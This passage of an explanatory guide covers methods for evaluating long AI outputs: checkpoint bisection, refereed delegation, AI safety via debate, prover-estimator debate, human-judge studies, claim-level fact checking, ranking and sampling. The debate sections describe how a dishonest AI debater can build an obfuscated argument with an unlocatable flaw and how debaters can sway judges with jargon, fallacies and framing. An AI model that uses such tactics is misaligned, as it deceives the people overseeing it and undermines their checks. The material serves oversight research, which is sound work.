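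One group read plain text. The others used one of three interactive displays: text that appeared one step at a time, a version that looked like computer code, or a graph with lines connecting each value to the values that produced it. All three also showed a summary of the problem and gave each quantity its own colour.

| Display | Correct verdict on the solution | Wrong step located | Average time per solution |
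|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code-like steps | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

People were more accurate on both measures with each interactive display than with plain text, but the differences in verdict accuracy among the three interactive displays were not statistically significant. None of the pairwise differences in time were significant either. The study therefore supports the claim that these displays help people find errors, but not that they save time.

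The graph may have helped because it shows what each step depends on. A student who doubts a value can follow the lines back to its inputs instead of searching the text for them. But the plain-text group also lacked the summary and the colours, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the graph.

Zhou and colleagues describe the first measure as error detection, though it includes verdicts on correct solutions. Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, more than the average with any display. The figures for locating the wrong step are more informative, because a student can't locate it by always giving the same verdict. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the study also provides little evidence about false alarms, which would matter a great deal to someone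 evaluating mostly correct outputs.

The solutions had only four to seven steps, so anyone could read them in full. A graph of 500 agent actions might be as hard to search as the log. The paper also reports the same test result, H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for verdicts, error location and time. Three different sets of measurements are unlikely to produce identical values, so at least two are probably misprints.

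### Checkpoints that an evaluator can test separately

A developer can make halving possible by having the agent save checkpoints, which are copies of the state of its work. Suppose an agent moves 48,210 customer records from an old system to a new one in 512 actions. Between batches, the two systems should always contain 48,210 records in total, but at the end they contain only 48,195. The evaluator can open the checkpoint nearest action 256 and check the total without knowing which records the agent should have moved by then.

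With m evenly spaced checkpoints in a log of n actions, the evaluator makes about log₂ m tests and then reads the n/m actions between the last good checkpoint and the first bad one. If a test takes t minutes and reading an action takes r minutes, the total is at most:

t log₂ m + rn/m

Suppose a test takes three minutes and reading an action takes half a minute. Reading all 512 actions takes more than four hours. With eight checkpoints the search takes at most 41 minutes, with 32 it takes 23, and with 64 it takes 22. With 128 it goes back up to 23, because each doubling adds another test but saves less reading than the previous one.

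Someone who sets up an agent for this kind of evaluation should ask for the following:

- **The state itself.** The agent's software should save the files, tables or code after each batch of work, as AgentStepper does after every tool call. A sentence saying that the work succeeded is not a checkpoint.
- **A test fixed in advance.** Good tests use something that should stay true throughout, such as a record count, or a result that should be ready by a certain point. They should not rely on the agent's own account. The 12 developers whom Yan and colleagues interviewed also doubted agents' summaries and preferred evidence of what the agents had done.
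- **Natural stopping places.** In the middle of a batch, a record may be in both systems or in neither, so a correct process could fail the test.
- **Everything needed to judge the state.** Each checkpoint should list the current assumptions, unfinished work and sources used, so that the evaluator doesn't have to read back through the log. If the agent relied on a web page, its software should save the page as the agent saw it.
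- **Links between steps.** If every step names the earlier results it used, the evaluator can trace a wrong value backwards and skip unrelated branches.
- **A safe way to restart.** Re-running a task should use a separate copy of the files and should not send real emails or payments. Restoration may still be imperfect. AGDebugger saves a web browser's address and position on the page, but can't restore everything that was happening on the site.
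- **The complete log.** Practitioners interviewed for *InconLens* (2026) wanted summaries that led down to the original messages, because they needed the raw evidence for a detailed diagnosis.

If a program can run the test, it should test every checkpoint. It will then find the first bad one even if a later action repaired the error and another brought it back. Halving is worth using when a person has to judge the checkpoints or when each test takes a lot of time or money.

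Like the grand total of the spreadsheet, a correct record count doesn't rule out other errors. An agent could keep all 48,210 records and still put thousands of telephone numbers in the wrong field, so the evaluator would need to test the contents of the records separately.

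## Using two AI systems to narrow a disagreement to one checkable step

A saved checkpoint helps only if the evaluator can tell whether it is right. In a long calculation or argument they often can't, because they don't know the correct result at the midpoint. But if a second AI system does the same task and reaches a different answer, the evaluator can compare the two systems' intermediate results and trace the disagreement to a step small enough to check by hand.

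### A dispute about 1,024 figures

Suppose a company has 1,024 scanned invoices and asks two AI systems for the total. System A answers $512,300 and system B answers $512,750. At half a minute per invoice, a person would need about eight and a half hours to find out which total is right. Instead, the evaluator asks each system for two subtotals, one for invoices 1 to 512 and one for invoices 513 to 1,024, and then does the following:

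1. Add up each system's two subtotals. They must equal the amount that the system has already given for the whole range. A system whose sums don't match has contradicted itself and loses the dispute.
2. Find a half for which the systems give different subtotals. There is always at least one, since equal subtotals would add up to equal totals.
3. Divide that half in two and ask both systems for the new subtotals.

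| Round | Half on which they agree | Half on which they differ | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–512 ($251,900) | 513–1,024 | $260,400 | $260,850 |
| 2 | 769–1,024 ($129,200) | 513–768 | $131,200 | $131,650 |
| 3 | 513–640 ($65,100) | 641–768 | $66,100 | $66,550 |
| 4 | 705–768 ($33,400) | 641–704 | $32,700 | $33,150 |
| 5 | 641–672 ($16,500) | 673–704 | $16,200 | $16,650 |
| 6 | 673–688 ($8,050) | 689–704 | $8,150 | $8,600 |
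| 7 | 689–696 ($4,100) | 697–704 | $4,050 | $4,500 |
| 8 | 701–704 ($2,070) | 697–700 | $1,980 | $2,430 |
| 9 | 697–698 ($1,062) | 699–700 | $918 | $1,368 |
| 10 | 699 ($506) | 700 | $412 | $862 |

The evaluator opens invoice 700, reads $412 and rules against system B. They have read two totals, 40 subtotals and one invoice. If each round takes a minute, settling the dispute takes about ten minutes, and doubling the number of invoices would add only one round.

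The method works if at least one system is honest and capable. Suppose system A gives the correct subtotal for any range the evaluator asks about. If system B gives a different subtotal for a range, it must also be wrong about at least one half of that range, because two correct subtotals would add up to the correct amount. B can move its $450 error around or split it between the halves, but it can't remove the error without contradicting itself. The evaluator doesn't need to know in advance which system is honest.

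The evaluator also makes few judgements that could go wrong, because they compare numbers for ten rounds and judge one invoice instead of judging ten midpoints themselves.

The procedure settles the dispute, but it does not show that system A's total is correct. If both systems misread invoice 12 in the same way, their readings match, and the procedure does not lead the evaluator to check that invoice. Two systems that use the same software to read the scans are likely to share such mistakes.

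### Refereed delegation of computation

Computer scientists developed this method for people who rent computing power from companies they don't trust. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) describes a weak computer, the client, that gives the same job to several servers. The client is sure to get the correct result if at least one server is honest, even if all the others give the same wrong answer, in which case a majority vote would fail.

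All the servers start from the same state, so if two of them end with different results, their states must match before some step and differ after it. The client finds that step by halving and carries it out itself. The search takes about 30 rounds for a run of a billion steps. The full state may fill gigabytes, so the servers send short fingerprints of it. The guarantee therefore assumes that the fingerprints come from a collision-resistant hash function, for which nobody can feasibly find two different states with the same fingerprint. Canetti and colleagues built a prototype for Windows programs and found it practical on commercial cloud servers.

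*Refereed Learning* (2025) extends the approach to measuring the quality of AI models, again with two competing systems, one of which is honest. In all this work, the referee is a program comparing items that either match exactly or don't, but arguments in ordinary language are harder to compare.

### AI safety via debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a similar contest with a human judge. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The aim is to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to answer unaided.

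One of their examples closely resembles the invoice dispute. One system, Alice, states how many prime numbers there are below some very large number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong, and the other system, Bob, points to that half. Alice then splits it in the same way, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single number. The judge adds and subtracts the counts in each round, then checks whether the last number is prime. For a range of about a billion numbers, this takes 30 rounds.

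Irving and colleagues suggest that long arguments in words can take the same form. A debater states the conclusion of the first half of the argument, and the debaters then choose which half to discuss. That intermediate conclusion provides the midpoint that ordinary prose lacks. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system writes a large code change, and another objects that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes one call to a software library, until they disagree only about which version of the library the company uses. A person can look that up without reading the code.

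The 2018 proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues call an empirical question. Its mathematical results also assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Such debaters would let a judge who can do only modest calculations settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

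#### Debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) replaces debaters that have unlimited computing power with ones whose work stays in reasonable proportion to the task. In one version, a debater states the result halfway through a computation and the opponent picks the half to dispute. In another, called cross-examination, a debater writes out every step, the opponent names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the invoice dispute, system B would list all 1,024 amounts and system A would point to number 700, so the evaluator would need no rounds of halving.

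The number of human judgements then doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but this result depends on demanding assumptions. The debaters must be able to write out an argument that people could check in full given enough time. They must also predict human judgements accurately, and those judgements must be right.

Even when the number of human ratings doesn't grow with the length of the output, it can be large. In one example, an AI system reviewing studies of caffeine and learning excludes one for a clear flaw and predicts that three quarters of human raters would agree about the flaw. If the opposing system objects, raters answer the question, and the first system wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters. The proof requires a very precise estimate of that share. Even if a small shift in people's judgements moves the final answer by no more than the same amount,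 the formula gives about 20 million ratings for the disputed step. A practical version would have to use far fewer, which would weaken the guarantee.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted how much of a debate the judge has to read. For a calculation of s elementary operations on bits, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits. For about a million operations that is 23 bits, of which 20 identify the operation the opponent disputes, two give its inputs and one gives its output. This bound again assumes all-powerful debaters, and also a judge who already knows what each operation is supposed to do. In an unfamiliar argument, the judge may have to read much more to assess even one step.

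### Arguments with a flaw that neither side can find

All of these procedures need an honest system that can locate its opponent's error. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), found that a dishonest debater can often prevent this by building a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Formal logic provides an example. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim, F. It picks a statement, P, that is about as likely to be true as false, and divides its argument into two parts, "P is true" and "if P is true, then F is true". Together the parts imply F. Because F is false, exactly one of them is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether P is true. The debater then defends each part in the same way, with new statements. After ten rounds, the argument rests on 1,024 statements, of which exactly one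 is false.

The honest opponent may be certain that F is false, but it can only assign each statement a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being true. If it chooses a half at random in each round, it reaches the false statement in one of every 1,024 debates on average. In the other 1,023, the judge checks a true statement and sides with the dishonest debater.

The invoice dispute can fail in the same way. Suppose system A knows the correct total from a bank statement but can only add up eight invoices at a time, so it can't tell which half of a larger range system B has misstated. If B's error is in one of the 128 blocks of eight, system A has a 1 in 128 chance of guessing which one. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup* (2020), describe a similar case in which the debaters can count small ranges exactly but have to estimate large ones. The dishonest debater adjusts its estimates slightly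 in every round so that they add up to its false total.

A sound argument can have hundreds of steps that all need to be right, so the judge can't simply reject any argument that is too long to check. A dishonest opponent can claim that such an argument contains an error without saying where. If the judge sides with the debater who made the argument whenever the opponent can't locate an error, obfuscated arguments win, but if the judge sides with the opponent, sound arguments lose.

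Barnes and Christiano also use RSA-2048 as an example, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test proves that it has factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater can still claim that there are no factors below a certain size and none above it, and an opponent who could reliably identify the false half could factor the number. They don't expect this argument to fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They were more worried by their physics debates, where they believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had studied. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step in the honest arguments on the same questions to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable.

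They concluded that a judge can trust a debate only if the argument is short enough for a random search to find an error, or robust enough that it would take many errors to make it wrong.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) answer this objection by changing who has to find the error. One system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true and doesn't have to argue against any of them. The prover then has to choose a claim whose probability is wrong and say whether that probability is too high or too low. The two systems repeat the process on that claim, and a person judges only the last claim they reach. The prover's reward depends on how large an error it exposes in the estimator's probabilities.

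The estimator can give each of the argument's 1,024 statements a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false. If the prover then picks a statement and shows that it is true, the estimate was off by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the prover earns almost nothing. The estimator therefore no longer loses just because it can't find the flaw.

The drawback is that some sound arguments also lose. Suppose all 1,024 steps of an argument are correct and the conclusion depends on each one. If the estimator gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true, independently of the others, these estimates imply only a 36% chance that the conclusion is true. The prover can't point to any step where the estimator is badly wrong.

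Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest prover only if its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each smaller claim by at most ε changes the conclusion's probability by at most ρε. When a conclusion needs all 1,024 steps, ρ is 1,024. Their example of a stable argument concludes that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of the studies do, the conclusion still holds even if a sixth of all the studies have critical flaws, and ρ is 4. The prover must also be able to answer every smaller claim in its own argument correctly.

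Without stability, the estimator can still defeat false arguments, so the protocol tends to reject sound arguments rather than accept false ones. The definition of stability in an earlier version of the paper caused an error in the main theorem, which a July 2026 revision corrected.

An evaluator can use the same idea informally by asking a second system how likely each part of an argument is to be true. If the conclusion depends on hundreds of uncertain parts all being true, the evaluator should not accept it just because the second system found no mistake.

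### Experiments with human judges

Barnes and colleagues ran the debates most similar to the invoice procedure at OpenAI in 2019, with people as both debaters and judges. They used short, tricky physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. At first the debaters exchanged text freely, but this didn't work reliably, even with very capable judges who spent about an hour on a debate. The dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them or steered the discussion away from weak points.

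The researchers then made the debates narrow step by step. In each round, both debaters supported their position with two to four claims in at most 250 characters and objected to each other's claims. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and the judge decided the whole debate on the last round. In a demonstration, the debaters disagree about whether there are eight or nine primes up to 20, then whether there are four or five up to 10, and finally whether there are one or two between 5 and 10, so the judge only has to know that 7 is the only prime in that range.

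In debates about physics questions, ambiguous terms caused problems. A dishonest debater could use "the displacement of the iceberg" to mean the ice and the air inside it in one round, and only the ice in the next. Barnes and colleagues responded with their own form of cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent from an earlier round that doesn't know how the debate has gone since. Because people can't be copied, teammates who had seen only the earlier rounds could stand in for the copy. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes, but they give no accuracy figures for the narrowing debates.

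Most later experiments had debaters exchange speeches instead. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer that is right half the time. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges in the same setting. That year, Kenton and colleagues used weak language models as judges instead of people. They found that when the debaters had no extra information, debate did not consistently beat answering the question directly. Part of the benefit in the earlier studies may therefore have come from what the debaters revealed about the hidden text.

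*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested how accurately people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after a consultancy. People were right 70.1% of the time after a debate.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments. Participants chose between two statements on a little-known topic in science or technology, such as supersonic airliners, then read an exchange and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three speeches of up to 100 words, so a whole debate takes at most two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The researchers also calculated how groups of participants would have voted.

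| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements after debate shown in the table are statistically significant, but the single judges started well below the 50% expected from guessing. Their final result corresponds to 53 of 92 answers correct, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in eleven. The difference from the final result with consultancy, 39 of 80, could also easily be due to chance. People's confidence was more informative. Carro and colleagues found that 74% of judgements made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were correct.

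Speeches also give debaters room to influence the judge by style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read a six-speech debate about who was guilty in a detective story. The session was meant to take about 15 minutes, including practice and questionnaires. In most of the debates, one side used longer speeches, jargon, fallacies or a framing that fixed attention on an early piece of information. These techniques moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only techniques that changed the verdict of at least one of six language models, so randomly chosen ones might have less effect.

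None of these studies from 2023 to 2026 narrowed a dispute step by step. They show that hearing two sides can help people judge short exchanges, but they don't test whether a person can settle a dispute about a long argument in a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the argument's length. To test that, researchers would need to run debates that narrow disputes over arguments of, say, 64, 256 and 1,024 steps. If the claim holds for people, each fourfold increase in length should add about two rounds' worth of time, and accuracy should stay the same.

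## Checking many independent claims: evidence beside each claim, ranking and sampling

Halving doesn't work on a long factual answer made up of independent claims, so an evaluator who needs certainty has to check every claim, though they can make each check faster. An evaluator who can accept that some errors may remain can start with the claims most likely to be wrong. If they only need to know how accurate the answer is overall, they can check a random sample.

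### Splitting the text into single claims

A sentence can be partly true. "Only one spacecraft has visited Neptune, and the planet has 50 moons" is right about the spacecraft and wrong about the moons. Two evaluators who must each give the sentence a single verdict may well disagree.

*FActScore* (2023), a measure of factual accuracy, avoids this problem by dividing a text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. The score is the share of these facts that a chosen source supports, so a text with 216 supported facts out of 240 scores 0.9. Earlier methods used similar units, such as the Pyramid method of 2004, which broke summaries into small units of content.

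The score ignores omissions, so a system can raise it by writing fewer, safer sentences. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists further assumptions: nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the information in the source doesn't conflict or overlap. The second assumption is often unrealistic, because a wrong dose in a medical report matters more than a wrong middle name but lowers the score by the same amount.

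Splitting a text into claims can also hide problems that involve more than one claim. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reader who noticed that a text mentioned an observation in 1054 and later gave 1968 as the date of the first detection. Someone who checks the two claims an hour apart could easily miss the conflict.

Evaluators agree more when they judge small units. In *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), people assessed 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles, once as a whole and once clause by clause. Three people judged each summary. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between their scores averaged 14.0 for whole-summary ratings and 7.8 for clause-by-clause scores. Some of this improvement is arithmetic, since an average of many yes-or-no verdicts varies less than a single overall rating. Evaluators can also agree and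 still be wrong. But unlike an overall rating, a verdict on a clause shows where the error is.

### Passages and explanations beside each claim

To check a claim, an evaluator has to find the evidence and then judge it. An AI system can save them the search by putting a passage from the source beside the claim. It can also explain why the claim is right, which saves even more time but makes people worse at noticing errors.

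Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared these options with 162 people. Each participant judged 15 AI-generated answers to questions about three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the answers were wrong, such as one that placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada. A third of the participants had the full article, a third had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third had a language model's explanation.

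| Support | Time per answer | Correct verdicts | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% |
| Explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% |

The last column follows from the two before it, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Right answers that people accepted count towards both the accepted answers and the correct verdicts, so they cancel out when one figure is subtracted from the other. If y is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, the difference is:

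0.3y − 0.3(1 − y) = 0.3(2y − 1)

For the explanation group the difference is 5.7 percentage points, so y is about 0.6.

The differences in correct verdicts were not statistically significant, but the people who read the explanation accepted about 98% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, so they were doing little more than agreeing. This would be even harder to see from the share of correct verdicts if errors were rarer. If only 5% of the answers were wrong and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, the explanation group would give correct verdicts 95% of the time and the passage group 84%, although the explanation group would miss three times as many errors.

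By the same calculation, people who used passages rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with 9% for those with the full article. Three paragraphs may not contain everything needed to confirm a list or a summary. The kind of support made no measurable difference to accuracy for simple answers such as a location. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the explanation.

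The explanations in this experiment were also one-sided. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, though it sometimes argued against a wrong answer. But participants had read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. A model that looked for errors might mislead people less.

An earlier experiment suggests that the problem would remain. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT whether claims were true, without telling it which side to take, and it was right 78% of the time. Eighty people then judged 20 claims each, half of them false, from a collection written to fool readers. The table shows how often people were right when ChatGPT's ordinary explanation reached the right answer and when it didn't.

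| Shown with the claim | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

People who read ChatGPT's explanations took about one minute per claim, while people who read passages took two and a half. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation were less accurate than people who read nothing. People who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself, so a consistent one would have been harder to catch.

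People shown both the passages and the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim and weren't significantly more accurate than with the passages alone. Seeing arguments for and against a claim made people less likely to follow ChatGPT's mistakes, but also less accurate when its ordinary explanation was right. The model was GPT-3.5. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but that doesn't show that people have become better at spotting them.

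A sensible arrangement is to show evaluators the passages first and the model's verdict only after they have recorded their own. Neither experiment tested this order.

Passages can also be incomplete. Si and colleagues showed people ten passages for each claim. These contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims, and people were less accurate on the rest. False claims are especially hard to check because the source may contain nothing about them, and a search tool will still return the closest match. An evaluator can confirm that a source supports a claim by reading one passage, but may have to search the whole source before concluding that it doesn't.

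This may be why highlighting hardly helped in a test by Krishna and colleagues. Evaluators checked clauses from summaries against stories of about 5,000 words. They were right 93% of the time without highlights and 92% with them, even when researchers had picked the highlights by hand. Automatic highlights did not save time overall, at 48.2 seconds per clause against 41.4 without them. They helped only at the start, before the evaluators knew the story. For the first five clauses, the time fell from 115.6 seconds to 84.6 with automatic highlights and to 60.4 with hand-picked ones. Evidence beside each claim should therefore help most when the claims come from many sources and the evaluator never gets to know any of them well.

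The checking time still grows in proportion to the number of claims. At the speeds Irons and colleagues measured, checking 240 claims would take about three hours with full articles, 2 hours 12 minutes with passages and 1 hour 42 minutes with explanations.

### Checking the likeliest errors first

An evaluator who has time for only 60 of 240 claims should start with the ones most likely to be wrong. A program can rank the claims, but the evaluator then depends on the ranking. Suppose 12 of the claims are false:

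| Ranking | Errors among the first 60 | Errors left | Errors expected in all 240, judging by the first 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 9 | 3 | 36 |
| Useless (random order) | 3 on average | 9 on average | 12 on average |
| Misleading | 1 | 11 | 4 |

The last column shows the result of treating the top of a ranked list as typical of the whole report. A good ranking makes the report look three times worse than it is, while a misleading one makes it look much better, so the evaluator is most reassured when most of the errors are still in the report. A ranking based on a system's own confidence can mislead in this way, because it puts errors the system made with high confidence at the bottom.

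Real rankings can be useful and still miss many errors. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested one on 46,479 items translated from Pali, an ancient Indian language. The top 20% of the list contained an estimated 40.0% of the major errors, and the top 40% contained 63.2%. Reading the top fifth therefore finds twice as many major errors as reading a random fifth. But about 2.2% of the items in the other four fifths have a major error, not much less than the 2.9% in the whole collection. A panel of language models identified the errors, so these figures leave out any that the panel missed.

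Some tools flag suspicious items instead of ranking them. If errors are rare, most flags are false alarms even when the tool is fairly accurate. If 20 of 1,000 references are invented, a tool that catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 13% of the 980 real ones produces 145 flags, of which only one in eight is correct. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that check citations, found similar figures. When about 2% of references were false, one in every 6 to 10 flags from the best tools was correct, compared with fewer than one in 35 from the most aggressive. Checking 145 references is still far less work than checking 1,000, but the flags only help if the evaluator doesn't start dismissing them after a run of false alarms.

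Mei and colleagues studied how people use a ranking when they can't check everything. Eighteen people had to verify a long AI-generated answer before handing it to a teammate, and could make only five checks. Each person did this twice, with different texts. For one text they used U-Lens, which marks doubtful words, claims and relations between claims, lists them by priority and explains what might be wrong with each. For the other, they saw every sentence labelled with its estimated support as low, medium or high.

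With U-Lens, participants wasted an average of 0.13 of their five checks on text without errors, compared with 1.75 with the labels. They also finished in 22.3 minutes instead of 28.8. Both displays used the same method to estimate the reliability of claims and sentences, based on signals recorded while the model wrote the text. The gain therefore seems to come largely from finer marking, ranking and explanation. Whole-number counts from 18 people can't average 1.75, but counts from 16 can, so this result probably leaves out two participants.

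U-Lens helped people choose what to check, but the study doesn't establish that it helped them judge whether what they checked was correct. They reached the right verdict in 72.5% of checks with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, and the difference was not significant. The researchers also avoided texts that were nearly free of errors. In a text with two errors, three of the five checks would find no error even if the ranking were perfect.

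The ranking affected how people read the rest of the text. Six participants worried that concentrating on the marked parts would fragment their reading or weaken their understanding of the whole. One admitted not reading the unmarked parts very carefully, and another said there was "no way" they would verify an unmarked sentence. Readers may therefore be less likely to notice an error the system fails to mark than they would be in text with no marks.

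An evaluator can guard against this by reserving some checks for unmarked claims. With 60 checks, they could take the top 40 claims from the list and pick 20 at random from the other 200. If the ranking is misleading and 11 errors are among those 200, the 20 random checks have a 70% chance of including at least one. Finding an error there warns the evaluator that the ranking has failed, which checking only the top 40 can't do. The evaluator should use only the random checks to estimate how many errors remain among the 200.

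### Sampling when the question is overall quality

Some decisions don't require finding every error. A company choosing between two AI systems, for instance, may only need to know which one makes fewer mistakes.

Krishna and colleagues tested whether evaluators could judge only half of the clauses in each summary. They compared these scores with scores based on all the clauses, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was between 0.78 and 0.89, so about 89% to 94% of pairs of summaries kept the same order (ignoring ties). The standard deviation between evaluators rose by 30% to 40%.

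That is a good result for half the work, but it doesn't show that evaluators can leave half of a summary unread. Each evaluator received a different random half, so three evaluators together would cover about seven eighths of the clauses. The full scores also included the half scores, which guarantees some agreement. Krishna and colleagues warn that the method may fail for summaries with very few errors, though the systems they tested made many.

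For a single long output, the evaluator can calculate how many checks they need. If a share p of the claims is false, a random claim is true with probability 1 − p, and k random claims are all true with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives:

k = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p)

If k random checks find no error, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p.

| Error rate to rule out | Checks without an error |
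|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A quick approximation is 3/p. It shows why high standards are expensive: a limit ten times lower needs about ten times as many checks.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) uses this calculation to work out when people could stop checking an AI system's drafts. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and an error that slips through takes up ten hours later. In Lijo's model, checking saves time only if more than 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of drafts contain an error. To establish with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, someone has to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

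The formula assumes that the sample is small compared with the text. In a report of 240 claims, 52 checks are enough to rule out an error rate of 5%, or 12 false claims. The sample must also be random, so a program should pick the claims from the whole report. An evaluator may favour claims that are easy to check, and the system that wrote the report should not influence the choice.

Sampling is a poor way to find a few serious errors. If three of the 240 claims are false, the chance that 60 random checks miss all of them is:

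(180/240) × (179/239) × (178/238) = 0.42

The chance of finding all three errors is 1.5%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the evaluator would have to check 151 claims. Sampling is therefore suitable when a few errors are tolerable, but not when a single wrong dose could harm a patient.

Even a sample that contains errors gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If 3 of 60 randomly chosen claims are wrong, the estimated rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval for a long text runs from about 1% to 14%.

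The formula also assumes the evaluator recognises every error they check. If they miss 30% of the errors, a text with 5% false claims looks like one with 3.5%, and they need 85 checks without finding an error instead of 59.

### Why evaluators miss rare errors

The miss rate probably rises as errors become rarer. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching images often overlook rare targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, write that making targets rare, with no other change to the task, can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%.

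Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why. People's ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably, but they needed more evidence before reporting a target, so they said "absent" more readily. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the published results may exaggerate the effect.

The effect was stronger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Evaluators of AI outputs seldom receive such feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate the effect for them.

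Still, people can miss many rare targets without feedback. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. The researchers gave no feedback in the main part, but told the students how common the cancerous cells would be. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those cells.

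In the experiment, majority votes among seven students missed even more cancerous cells than individual students did. If each person independently recognises a target with probability p, the majority of three recognises it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. A second evaluator may add little protection if both expect to find nothing. Looking again whenever any evaluator reports an error avoids this but produces more false alarms.

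One kind of target can be rare even when targets in general are not. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied millions of searches for banned objects in simulated luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the objects that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%. By analogy, an evaluator who keeps finding wrong dates might overlook the one place where a report reverses cause and effect.

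Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argue that many misses are hasty responses, which people correct if they get the chance. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, mainly blame drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. Letting evaluators revise their verdicts and take breaks would be easy and would address both causes.

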